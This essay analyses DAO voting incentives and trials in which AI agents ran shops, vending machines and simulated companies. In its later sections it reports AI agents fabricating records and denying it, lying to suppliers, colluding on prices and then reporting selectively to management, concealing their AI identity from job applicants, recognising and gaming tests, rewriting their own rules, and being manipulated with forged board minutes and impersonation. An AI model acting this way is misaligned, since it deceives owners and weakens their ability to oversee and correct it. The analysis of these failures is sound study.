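Delegation was supposed to help by letting a holder assign her votes to someone who follows the DAO's affairs, while she keeps the tokens and can take the votes back at any time. At Compound, Uniswap and the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which provides readable names for blockchain addresses, tokens carry no vote until the holder delegates them, either to herself or to someone else. In September 2025, holders had delegated about 19% of all tokens at Compound and Uniswap and 4% at ENS.

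Where delegation is popular, it tends to concentrate votes further. In about a fifth of the 48 DAOs, the ten largest delegates' share of the votes was more than five percentage points higher than that of the ten largest direct voters. At Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, the difference was 19.5 points. One reason is that a wallet can usually delegate to only one address. The exception is 0x, which lets holders split their votes among several delegates. Delegation there has spread voting power more widely.

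Some holders may skip votes because they trust the regular voters, and turnout alone isn't enough to tell trust from indifference. *Democracy for DAOs* (2025) raises a similar difficulty about high approval rates and fast decisions, which could reflect either agreement or centralization. In Compound's vote of July 2024, staying away clearly wasn't consent. Humpy's group had already lost twice, and Pahari and colleagues report that fewer votes opposed each new attempt, probably because members expected to defeat the group again. The group then cast 82% of its votes in the last 34 minutes.

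### Why a small holder abstains

Suppose a DAO has a treasury of $20 million, and a woman owns 0.01% of its tokens. If the tokens entitle her to a proportional share, she has $2,000 at stake. If her vote has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the result, voting against a proposal to empty the treasury is worth $2 to her. Reading the proposal takes half an hour, which costs her $10 if she values her time at $20 an hour.

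She also doesn't know in advance which proposals are harmful. If one in 100 would empty the treasury, reading an average proposal is worth only two cents to her. It is worth up to $200,000 to all the members together, but 99.99% of that goes to other people. Each member would therefore prefer that someone else do the reading, which economists call free-riding.

A large holder has much more to gain from reading proposals. Someone with 5% of the tokens has $1 million at stake. If her vote is decisive one time in ten, reading an average proposal is worth $1,000. The same incentives can produce both low turnout and control by a few.

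Half an hour may not be enough to understand a proposal, either. *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared proposals' written descriptions with the code that would run if they passed. Only 34% of the descriptions mentioned what the code would do, and fewer than 30% of those explained it completely. For about nine in ten proposals, a member would have had to read the code to know exactly what she was approving.

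Members can vote with less effort by following cues. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) finds that votes are associated with how the proposal's author voted and with an option's position on the ballot. Copying the author can be sensible because she may know more than other members, but the order of the options carries much less information.

### What a token holder owns

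In the example, tokens carry a claim on the treasury, but real tokens often carry only votes, which makes the holder's stake smaller and less certain. According to a common explanation that Falk and colleagues mention, people pay for such tokens because they expect to eventually vote themselves part of the revenue.

Even where tokens do pay an income, many holders have given up the vote to get it on better terms. Curve, a currency exchange, shares its profits with people who lock up their tokens for up to four years. A company called Convex will lock up the tokens for them and take the votes, in return for most of the profits and a substitute token they can sell whenever they like. Pahari and colleagues report that by September 2025 such intermediaries had 53% of the votes at Curve, 57% at Angle and 65% at Balancer. This is better evidence of indifference than low turnout, because the holders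 chose to give their votes away, although many may have done so mainly to avoid the four-year lock.

A DAO's voters may also not control its name. DL News reports that the trademarks of many blockchain finance projects belong to the company that developed the project, as with Uniswap Labs, while other projects, such as Lido, have given theirs to a foundation. *SEC Staff Says Token Holders Who Vote Don't Automatically Control a Network* (Daodu, 2026) describes November 2026 guidance from the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission that also separates voting from control.

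### Aave's dispute over its website

Aave's token holders control its lending programs and treasury, but a separate company, Aave Labs, runs the website that many customers use to access the lending programs. Customers can also swap currencies on the website, and for years some of the money from these swaps went to the DAO.

In December 2025 a delegate made a few test swaps and found that a fee of 0.15% to 0.25% was going to an address that didn't belong to the Aave DAO. EzR3aL (2025) estimated in *Aave Cowswap Integration*, an open letter on the DAO's forum, that the fees came to at least $10 million a year, and asked whether Aave Labs had made this decision alone. Public dashboards had shown the DAO's income from swaps falling since the second quarter.

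Aave Labs replied that the website was its own product and that the DAO governed only the lending programs. It described the earlier payments as donations of $200,000 to $250,000 a quarter. Those payments had come to up to about $1 million a year, while the new fee brought in at least ten times as much. No rule assigned the new income to anyone, so it went to Aave Labs, which controlled the website. Aave Labs pointed out that the DAO could build its own website, but the delegate objected that the DAO couldn't use the Aave name without infringing a trademark.

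Ernesto Boado, a co-founder of the DAO contractor BGD Labs, then proposed that the DAO take over the name, the internet domains and the social media accounts. DL News reports that Aave Labs put his proposal to a vote without consulting him, and critics accused the company of rushing the vote through over Christmas. The result was 3.5% in favor, 55.3% against and 41.2% abstaining, according to the tally published with Boado (2025), in *[ARFC] $AAVE token alignment. Phase 1*. Voters used about 1.8 million of the 16 million tokens, or 11%. Someone on the losing side called this turnout a record in the proposal's forum thread.

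According to the same post, about 1,100 voters abstained or voted in favor, while about 100 voted against, and most of the votes against came from a few connected addresses. On those figures, the average opponent had nearly 14 times as many tokens as the average voter in the other group. The post treats the abstentions as a protest, which is a partisan reading. The proposal would have failed even if everyone who abstained had supported it.

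The losing side still got much of the money. In early 2026 Aave Labs offered to pay the DAO all revenue from its Aave products, including $12–24 million a year from swaps. In return, it asked for $25 million for one year's work, 75,000 Aave tokens over four years, and further grants (Aave Labs' *[ARFC] Aave Will Win Framework*). The proposal narrowly passed a preliminary vote in March (The Block, *'Aave will win' proposal clears temp check with 52.6% backing*, 2026). It passed the binding vote in April with about 75% (Oramas, *Aave DAO Approves $25M Grant Despite Internal Pushback*, 2026).

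The price was roughly what the website earned. Aave Labs also took over most of the work of two departing contractors, BGD Labs and the Aave Chan Initiative, which had cost the DAO about $9 million a year. Subtracting that leaves $16 million for the first year, not counting the tokens and further grants. Aave Labs had a strong bargaining position because it could have kept the fees if the talks had failed.

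The settlement also made the DAO more dependent on Aave Labs. A third contractor, Chaos Labs, also announced its exit, after disputes over transparency and the definition of revenue. Fewer firms that already know the DAO's systems are now available to replace Aave Labs, so the DAO has a weaker fallback in the next negotiation. The question of who would hold the brand stayed open longer. In October, Aave proposed a Cayman Islands foundation, with no members, to hold the DAO's trademarks, domains and code in later phases (Jones (2026), in *Aave proposes Cayman foundation for DAO intellectual property*).

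### Moves toward central control

Aave Labs argued that the DAO could build products itself but would probably be slower, because the work of collective governance is "inherently difficult to scale". Other DAOs have also moved power to a few people or considered doing so, for different reasons.

Members of Compound and Indexed Finance gave up some control for security. Compound's members appointed a guardian after the 2024 vote. Feichtinger and colleagues report that Indexed Finance's members went further after two takeover attempts in 2023, giving control of the remaining tokens to a shared wallet run by former contributors. These members concluded, in effect, that they couldn't count on enough votes to stop a third attacker.

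A 2025 proposal at ENS would have closed the working groups that spent the DAO's money and transferred their wallets to one administrator and four signers. The stated reasons were subjective decisions by insiders, perverse incentives, and the view that "bad contributors make good contributors leave". The administrator would mostly have made payments and collected reports, so the proposal was meant to reduce discretion as well as the number of people who had it.

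The gaming project Illuvium and ParagonsDAO have a milder form of central control. Their members elect a council of seven every six months, so they have one decision to study instead of dozens. But a holder can't withdraw her vote from a council member before the term ends, whereas she could withdraw it from a delegate. The outgoing council also has to hand over the shared wallet, because no program transfers it automatically.

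### AI delegates

An AI could remove the main reason holders abstain, the effort of reading proposals. If software can study a proposal for one cent, doing so is worthwhile even for a holder who gains only two cents. The survey *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) lists ten projects in which AI agents take part in governance, including Governatooorr, a delegate built on the Autonolas platform.

*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model as a voter on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, including Aave, Lido and Uniswap. For each proposal, the system gathered the text, the forum discussion, the voting pattern and market data. The model then picked the option it judged best for the organization's long-term growth and gave its reasons. The paper reports that the model's choices agreed strongly with the actual results, whether votes were counted by voter or by token.

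This shows that a language model can easily produce plausible votes, but not that the votes are good. The model could see how the voting was going, so it may partly have copied the majority. High agreement can also be easy to reach, since a program that always votes yes will match 90% of outcomes if 90% of proposals pass. Judging votes by whether they match the outcome would also count a vote for BonkDAO's fatal proposal as correct. The outcomes reflect what a few large holders wanted, and an absent small holder may want something else.

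The more basic objection is that the holder now has to monitor her delegate. Checking whether an AI votes in her interest could take hours, and the benefit to her is as small as before. A human delegate at least has a reputation to lose. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) warns that influence could pass to whoever controls the most sophisticated agents. This wouldn't require many votes, since an AI delegate with 12% of Aave's tokens would have outvoted everyone else combined in the record vote of December 2025. *Toward Web 4.0* suggests a cap on the voting power of AI agents but notes that no DAO enforces one.

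An AI could read proposals and warn members about dangerous ones instead of voting. Ma and colleagues built such a tool from language models and program analysis, and it detected all 13 recent attacks they tried it on. A tool that only warns leaves the decision with the members and gives the AI's operator less power. Its value would depend on how many false alarms it raises, because members who already ignore proposals will soon ignore warnings if many are false.

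### A single owner

The owner of the teapot shop can't free-ride, because nobody else will read her agent's decisions if she doesn't. She also gets the whole benefit of catching a mistake, and her decision is final. Suppose checking a decision takes five minutes of her time, worth $2.50, and 2% of the agent's decisions would lose all the money involved. She should check any decision that involves more than $125. For the shareholder who owns 0.01% and whose vote decides the outcome once in 1,000 times, the same calculation puts the threshold at $1.25 billion.

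DAO turnout is a poor predictor of how often a sole owner will check on an AI agent. It is more relevant to a company or fund that an AI manages for thousands of small investors, because each investor would have much the same reason to abstain as a token holder.

But a sole owner's time is limited. If the agent makes 60 decisions a day above $125, checking them all takes five hours. Voters in Tchuente's study began to fall behind at about nine proposals a quarter, and the agent in Andon Labs' San Francisco shop described making dozens of decisions a day. The comparison is loose, because DAO members are mostly volunteers and many shop decisions are trivial. Still, Aghion and Tirole's model implies that a sole owner will leave more to the agent as the number of decisions grows, even though she has no free-rider problem.

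Dashboards had shown for months that Aave's income was falling, but the delegate had to make a few test swaps to find out where the missing fees were going. The shop's owner could likewise buy a teapot from her own website occasionally and check that the payment reaches the company's bank account.

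## Businesses that AI agents have run

In spring 2025, an agent running on Claude managed a small store in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It was one of the first shops run by an AI. For a time, the agent told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up, an error that a test purchase would have exposed. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the store did over about a month.

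Since then, companies have put AI agents in charge of more vending machines, a shop, a café and a few businesses that already had owners. These trials show who held each of the five powers when something went wrong. But the trials are few, the businesses are small, and most of the accounts come from the companies that ran the trials. Andon Labs took part in every trial described here except Skyfall AI's, and it gets attention from entertaining failures as well as successes.

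### An office shop

The store consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to sell, what to charge and when to reorder, and it answered customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Its instructions began "You are the owner of a vending machine" and told it to make a profit.

Claudius had almost none of an owner's powers. Its email tool couldn't send real email, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling it, so every purchase depended on people. Anthropic and Andon Labs also wrote its instructions, controlled its access, chose the model and could close the store. Yet the published part of the instructions mentions Andon Labs only as a helper that charges by the hour for physical work. Taken literally, this would mean Claudius could replace its supervisors, and at one point it did threaten to find another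 restocking service.

Claudius did control prices, and its pricing lost money. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost. It bought many of them to sell for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the store's value. Staff talked it into discount codes and free items, including a cube. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. When an employee questioned giving staff 25% off when 99% of customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced the end of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

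A discount costs the owner money even though no unusual payment leaves the bank. If the teapot shop's agent buys a teapot for $40 and sells it for $25, the bank's records show ordinary payments to a supplier and from a customer. The $2,000 limit on orders doesn't prevent this loss, so the owner would also need a limit on prices, such as a checkout that blocks sales below cost.

Claudius refused when staff ordered sensitive items or asked how to make harmful substances. The published part of its instructions covers neither, so the refusals probably came from the model's training. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant also explains the discounts. If so, Anthropic's choices as the model's vendor determined much of what the store's instructions had left open.

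Claudius's records were unreliable too. On 31 March it reported a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. When employees objected that it had no body, it tried to email Anthropic's security team. Its notes then recorded a meeting with security that never took place. An owner who supervised Claudius by reading its notes would not have known that the meeting was invented.

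Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, and current models are much more capable, so its business sense is a poor guide to theirs. But the difference between controlling payments and controlling prices doesn't depend on the model.

### Purchases and promises

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with total sales of just over $14,000. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in.

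People still took the final step in every purchase, which stopped at least one fraud. The agents could see only the names of Slack users, so somebody created a profile identical to that of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each, but the human who had to place the order didn't. Human reviewers also stopped an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which an agent asked to license algorithms for a customer who pretended to have $1 million.

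The purchase check didn't cover what agents promised customers. During a "happy hour", one agent offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer asked for 1,000 of these credits, and the agent agreed to give him $50,000 of credit for $1,000. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying. It also agreed to sell another customer a Tesla Cybertruck for $1.

After somebody questioned the happy hour's finances, the agent worked out that the orders would cost about $493,000 to fill and had brought in $40. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually canceled the orders. Canceling was easy because the customers worked at technology companies and were mostly trying to trick the agent, but an ordinary shop's customers might have insisted on their orders. The agent asked for help only after a person had pointed out the problem.

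Andon Labs' staff read almost every customer conversation. They couldn't read all of the agents' other output, so they had other AI models scan it in overlapping pieces and flag obvious misbehavior. Each piece was too short for these models to tell whether an agent's statements were true. In one case, an agent running on GPT-5 told an Andon Labs employee that it used a script to fill Amazon shopping carts. He was fairly sure it had no such script and asked whether it was lying. It denied lying and gave the script's name and settings. When he threatened to replace its model or shut it down, it offered to stop using the script but still didn't admit to inventing it.

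He caught this because his company had built the agent's tools. The teapot shop's owner would have more trouble, since her freelancer set everything up and she may not know what the agent can do.

Andon Labs saw no agent refuse maintenance or shutdown. This is mildly reassuring, although the agents had few ways to resist and the models were weaker than today's.

### One AI supervising another

For the second phase of the office project, Anthropic used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Anthropic gave Claudius a customer database, a web browser, an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost, and a way to collect payment before ordering. It still gave Claudius no way to pay, so that Claudius would have to check with a human before buying anything. Anthropic's December report on this phase, *Project Vend* (2025), says that weeks with a negative profit margin largely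 disappeared. The business also expanded to New York and London.

Claudius also got an AI "chief executive" named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and declared that all financial decisions needed its approval. On paper, this was the separation that Fama and Jensen recommend, with one agent proposing decisions and another ratifying them.

The number of discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour, the chief executive, approved about eight in nine requests for lenient treatment of customers. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. These can cost more than the discounts they replace. A 20% discount on a $10 item costs the shop $2, while a full refund costs $10. Anthropic thinks the business may have started making money in spite of Seymour.

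Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and, according to Anthropic, shared many of its blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract that fixed a January price for a large amount of onions, Seymour was enthusiastic and drafted terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, with the two sides settling the difference from the market price. Neither agent knew that a 1958 US law bans onion futures or checked whether the contract was legal, and Seymour dropped the plan only after another employee told them about the law. Left alone overnight, the two agents sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours.

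Anthropic told Claudius to research the price and delivery time of a new product before quoting them, a simpler change that seems to have helped more. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. A third agent, which made custom clothing, also did well, perhaps because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same period, and the staff grew tired of haggling, so nobody knows how much each change contributed. The trial is fair evidence against giving a manager a supervisor that runs on the same model and has no independent information. It is weaker evidence about a supervisor from another vendor, or one with the narrow task of rejecting any sale below cost.

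### Forged board papers

Agents also had trouble working out who their superiors were. One of Andon Labs' agents created its own board of directors and made a trusted customer its chairman. At Anthropic, Claudius held a vote on the new chief executive's name. An employee claimed, without evidence, that his whole part of the organization had voted for one name, and Claudius eventually announced that a human colleague named Mihir was the actual chief executive. The project's supervisors had to return the post to Seymour.

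In November 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a vending machine run by an AI agent called Claudius in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal* for about three weeks. Joanna Stern, who looked after the machine, describes the trial in an article that To Vima republished. The first version of Claudius followed its rules until nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. Katherine Long spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a day on which everything was free. A colleague then told it to stop charging, citing a company rule he had made up, and it cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and it was soon more than $1,000 in debt.

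The second version had the newer model and Seymour as its boss, and for a while it refused discounts. Long then gave Claudius a document claiming that the business was a Delaware public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's staff. She also supplied invented minutes of a board meeting that listed people from the chat as directors. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and temporarily halted all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, and after the two discussed it, Seymour gave in and everything became free again.

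The story that journalists deposed an AI chief executive with forged papers is therefore true, and it comes from someone who was there and could read the agents' private chat. But the invented board never gained any of the five powers. Andon Labs could still change the instructions or switch the agents off, and it eventually ended the trial. The journalists only had to convince the agent, because the cabinet had no lock and customers paid on an honor system.

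A human manager who received such minutes could phone the person who hired him or check with the state of Delaware whether the company existed. He would probably notice that the new directors were customers who wanted free snacks. Claudius had only text to judge from, and the customers wrote far more of it than the owner did. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggest that the growing number of messages made the agent lose track of its original goals. Anthropic adds that this version of Claude had fewer safeguards than the one it sells.

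DAOs have the opposite weakness. Forged minutes would have no effect on BonkDAO's program, which counts only tokens, but it executed the orders of a stranger who had bought enough of them. An AI manager can check whether an order makes sense, but it may follow one without votes, shares or a signature to support it. The teapot shop's agent would need a way to recognize its owner that a customer can't imitate. The MacBook episode shows that a name on an email isn't enough. A channel that only the owner can write to would be better, if the agent treats orders from anywhere else as requests.

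### A shop with a lease and staff

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by the agent Luna. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna got $100,000, a company card and internet access. Luna designed the brand, commissioned a mural and chose the stock. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* adds that Luna also decided the opening hours, supplier contracts and choice of staff. In a piece it published 13 days after the shop opened, Luna said that it had access to the bank account and that no human had pre-approved its recent orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards.

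As far as outsiders can tell, the powers were divided as follows:

| Power | Anthropic's office shop | Andon Market |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To spend money | People, at the agent's request | Luna, with a card that Andon Labs provided |
| To set prices | Claudius | Luna |
| To change the instructions | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Andon Labs |
| To grant and revoke access | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Andon Labs |
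| To replace the model | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Andon Labs, or Anthropic by withdrawing it |
| To close the business | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Andon Labs, which signed a three-year lease |

The main change is that Luna could spend money by itself. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 extras on sale. It also tried to hire a painter for the storefront and picked one in Afghanistan. These mistakes were cheap, but the lease is a much bigger commitment, and Andon Labs still has to honor it if Luna fails.

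By August the shop had made sales but no profit. Andon Labs says it never expected one and presents the shop as a controlled experiment, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for it beyond marketing. Either way, the shop is a poor test of whether an owner would correct a manager that loses money, because this owner was willing to pay for experimental results or publicity.

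Hiring is a clearer example of a decision that nobody had settled in advance. Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone, sometimes offering work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It explained that mentioning this in the job listing "would confuse candidates" and deter good ones. Andon Labs could have required disclosure with one sentence of instructions. It didn't, and Luna decided that the shop's interest in attracting applicants outweighed their interest in knowing.

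Luna also held so much of the authority that the shop struggled when Luna was offline. During one such period in June, two staff members of a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy mugs. The employee on duty wasn't authorized to accept cash, a card or an online payment. The pair then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks. Luna sent payment links that failed, and the mugs arrived broken. An owner who delegates everything to an agent needs someone else authorized to make simple decisions when the agent is down. Moneywise also reports that Luna forgot to schedule any staff for the shop's second day.

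The staff of Andon Labs' café in Stockholm knew things that its AI manager, Mona, didn't. Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. When the staff pointed this out, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its odd purchases on a shelf that customers could see and called it the "Hall of Shame".

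Aghion and Tirole expect real authority to go to whoever has the information, but here the agent had the authority to order even though the baristas had the information. The baristas' shelf made the agent's mistakes public but didn't let the staff stop an order. Letting them hold any delivery for a day might have worked better, because they would have known at once that the eggs were useless.

### The first dismissal

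In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The company wrote in a blog post, quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), that, to its knowledge, no AI boss had fired a human before. It also admitted that "we had to remind her to act".

According to TechFeed's summary of a report in the technology publication The Decoder, the staff handbook required a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, and dismissal if they continued. Luna had written this rule itself but lost track of the handbook. It logged only six of the employee's 17 late arrivals and did not comment on the other 11. On one of the employee's solo shifts, the shop opened 68 minutes late. According to The Next Web, Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training for months but took no further action.

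Andon Labs then told Luna to search its memory for the policy and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissing the worker, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. In Fama and Jensen's terms, Luna at most helped initiate the decision, and Andon Labs ratified and implemented it. Bernama's headline, *AI Store Manager Recommends Firing 1st Human Employee In San Francisco* (2026), is therefore more accurate than the company's own description.

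The recommendation is also weak evidence of how Luna would have judged alone, because a supervisor had more or less suggested the answer by telling Luna to reread the lateness policy and asking whether a worker with 17 late arrivals was a good fit. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thought a human boss would have fired the worker much sooner. He said the company would have intervened if the decision had been illegal or unethical.

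The months before the dismissal are more informative about control. By ignoring the worker's late arrivals, Luna in effect decided to keep the worker, and no approval rule could catch this because Luna had proposed nothing. Andon Labs had to notice the problem by itself. An owner who has to approve every proposal from her AI manager can still miss what it doesn't propose, such as answering a complaint or collecting a debt.

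Reports differ on which model was managing the shop. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6 and TechFeed names Claude Opus 4.8. One of them may be wrong, or Andon Labs may have switched models and kept the manager's name.

The employee had some protection because Andon Labs was the legal employer and guaranteed the staff's pay. In its launch post, quoted by Fortune, the company promised that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", but added "For now." Petersson also told Fortune that the Stockholm café had passed an inspection by Sweden's labor authorities. This is some evidence that an AI-managed workplace can meet ordinary legal standards, at least when a human company backs it.

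### Businesses with other owners

The researchers who supervised the agents in these trials expected them to fail. Andon Labs' Pion platform gives outside users the same kind of AI manager. A user like the teapot shop's owner has less time than a research team and knows less about how the system works. In 2025 Andon Labs could read almost every customer conversation because it had only seven machines. It can't do that for many outside businesses, so users will have to monitor the agents themselves or trust other AI models to do it.

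Pion also puts another company between the owner and the model vendor. If the platform controls the logins and chooses the models, it holds two of the five powers in someone else's business. Whose name is on the bank account then matters a lot, because an owner who can go to the bank herself can stop payments without the platform's help.

Andon Labs' views on human supervision are unclear. *Andon Labs*, a profile on the website of Y Combinator, one of its investors, describes the company's aim as autonomous organizations without humans in the loop and includes the statement that "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage". Yet the company promised in its safety report to keep a human involved in high-stakes actions until its models and controls were robust enough, and a human check prevented the $5 MacBook sales. The two positions are compatible if the company thinks human checks work for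 now but won't keep up as the number of decisions grows.

Skyfall AI's system Steve-001 comes closer to ordinary business, because it runs three acquired companies that were already operating. Skyfall reported in November 2026 that revenue had grown by 127.7% at one of them, while at another it was 3% lower than at purchase. The third was too new to judge. One rise and one fall are little evidence of whether the system manages well. Revenue can also grow while a company loses money, as when it spends $100,000 on advertising to bring in $80,000 of new sales. A fair test would compare these companies with similar ones that kept their human managers.

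Skyfall's owner approves major decisions, but the system rewrote its own rules after two of its agents kept passing a task back and forth. For residual control, this internal change is the most interesting event at Skyfall. It was probably a sensible repair. Few owners would want to be told about a problem this small, and a human office manager who saw two colleagues returning the same form to each other would also decide which of them should handle it.

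"Major" needs a definition, and someone has to apply it. If the system decides which of its decisions are major, the owner can approve or reject only those it sends her. A rule about which payments need approval is major, even if it is in the same file as a minor rule about who handles a form. A change to the rules can remove a safeguard, as at Term Finance. A system that can edit all its own rules might do this without bad intent, because the safeguard was slowing down a task.

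If the owner could have stopped a change like Skyfall's before it took effect, the system was using power she had delegated but still controlled. If she could only read about the change afterward, the system had real authority over its own rules, and she would have to find the change before she could reverse it.

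## Experiments on AI managers and on the limits their vendors set

In a simulation, researchers can compare AI managers by giving each the same money and the same market. They can't do this with the San Francisco shop, because nobody can rerun its first months with a different manager. Most of these simulations measure only profit. A separate experiment on business advice tested how far an organization can move a commercial model away from the answers its vendor's training favors.

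### A software company with $1 million

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts an AI agent in charge of a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. For 500 simulated days, the agent sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large customers. The company pays costs immediately but receives revenue later, and the agent has to infer customer satisfaction from cancellations and complaints. If the company's cash falls below zero, the run ends in bankruptcy. Otherwise, the score is the cash left on the last day.

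In the June 2026 results, only three of 14 models finished their best run with more than $1 million. Claude Fable 5 came first with $47.15 million, according to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*. Chen and colleagues also tried a fixed set of rules with no language model. It kept prices constant, concentrated on a few customer groups and bought computing capacity based on recent use. It made $15.76 million, more than all but the top three models.

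The July version of the paper covers 16 models, and none of them beat the fixed rules. Fable 5 still came first, but its best run ended with $12.63 million, about a quarter of the earlier figure. GPT-5.6 Sol followed with $11.31 million. Each model had only three runs, so luck may matter a good deal. The agents also acted less often and earned less when Chen and colleagues replaced their own simple agent software with the coding assistants Claude Code and Codex.

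Fixed rules also did fairly well in *CEO Arena* (2026), where AI-run companies competed for 500 days. The company that followed fixed rules never went bankrupt and ranked fourth, behind three of the eight models. An owner can also read such rules beforehand and know what they will do, an advantage that neither score measures, although the rules, like a DAO's program, couldn't answer a pottery's email.

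One model's strategy in CEO-Bench is more relevant to residual control than the amounts earned. Claude Opus 4.8 first built up a larger customer base than Fable 5. Midway through, it switched to what Chen and colleagues call "harvesting mode", cutting expenses and changing little else, and it lost all its customers. This can be a good way to have cash at the day 500 deadline, but a company without customers is worth much less after that. The agent decided for itself whether to sacrifice the business to meet its goal, a decision a real owner would probably want to make.

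The owner might have noticed the change early enough, because Opus 4.8 recorded it in its memos. Every week, the agents also had to forecast the company's cash four weeks ahead. Even an owner who doesn't understand the market could compare these forecasts with the results to judge how well her manager understands the business. But nobody played the owner in these runs, so they don't show whether she would have read the memos or what she could have done about them.

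In the June results, a model's limits also interrupted its work. One of Fable 5's three runs ended because the model refused to continue, and in the other two some requests went to Opus 4.8 instead, The Decoder reports. At a real company, the refusal would have left the owner without a manager, and the switch to Opus 4.8 would have meant that a substitute made some of the decisions, perhaps without the owner knowing.

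### A price pact between vending machines

Andon Labs' simulations use a smaller business. Backlund and Petersson's original *Vending-Bench* (2025) scored agents on the net worth of a vending business, including unsold stock. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lasts a simulated year and counts only the final bank balance. The agent starts with $500 and has to find suppliers and bargain with them by email. In Andon Labs' September report, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182.

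Chen and colleagues object that a language model plays the suppliers and may reward promises that a real supplier would ignore. Agents may also realize that the business isn't real. Claude Fable 5.2, a newer model, came only 12th. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), it recognized the test and remembered the paper that describes it. When a supplier went bankrupt or a customer complained, it suspected a trap. It also placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices. The same model might behave quite differently in a real shop.

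In the Arena version of the test, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email each other. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a July game between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 on a simulated tourist street. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol then cut its own price to $2.14.

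Suppose that 300 tourists a day each buy one bottle from the cheapest machine. Under the pact, each agent sells 100 bottles and makes $65. If Sol charges a cent less, it sells all 300 and makes $192, and the others make nothing. Once the others match its price of $2.14, each agent makes $64. In the actual game, Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it soon matched Sol's price.

The agents could also write to their "management", which always replied that it might or might not act on the report, but never acted. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but told Sol that it wouldn't file a report, because it considered Sol's price cut competitive, not fraudulent. When Opus matched the lower price, Sol asked management to fine or disqualify Opus.

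The agents therefore decided what management heard about the pact. An owner who relied on their reports would have learned of it late, from the agent that had proposed it and then broken it. In the United States, competitors who agree on a minimum price are usually breaking the law, so a real owner could be sued over an agreement she had never heard of.

Miranda (2026) reports in *Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana y eligió mentir* that Opus 5 also lied to suppliers. The three models Andon Labs tested in September didn't collude, but all deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Gains from deception count toward the final bank balance like any others. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four Arena games that month.

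### Testing whether an owner could step in

*AutoVend* (2026) introduces a similar test with 20 vending sites. It also lists several other tests that simulate online stores or a supermarket, and says they judge agents mainly by the economic result. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* uses real businesses, but it allowed the agents no human help, and all 15 businesses lost money within 77 hours, as Faisal reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026).

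A profit score can favor agents that don't consult anyone. Suppose a vending agent sells $40 worth of drinks a day and its owner takes a day to answer a question. If the agent asks about ten orders and has nothing to sell while it waits, it loses $400 in sales. Its score improves only if the owner's answers prevent mistakes that would have cost more than that.

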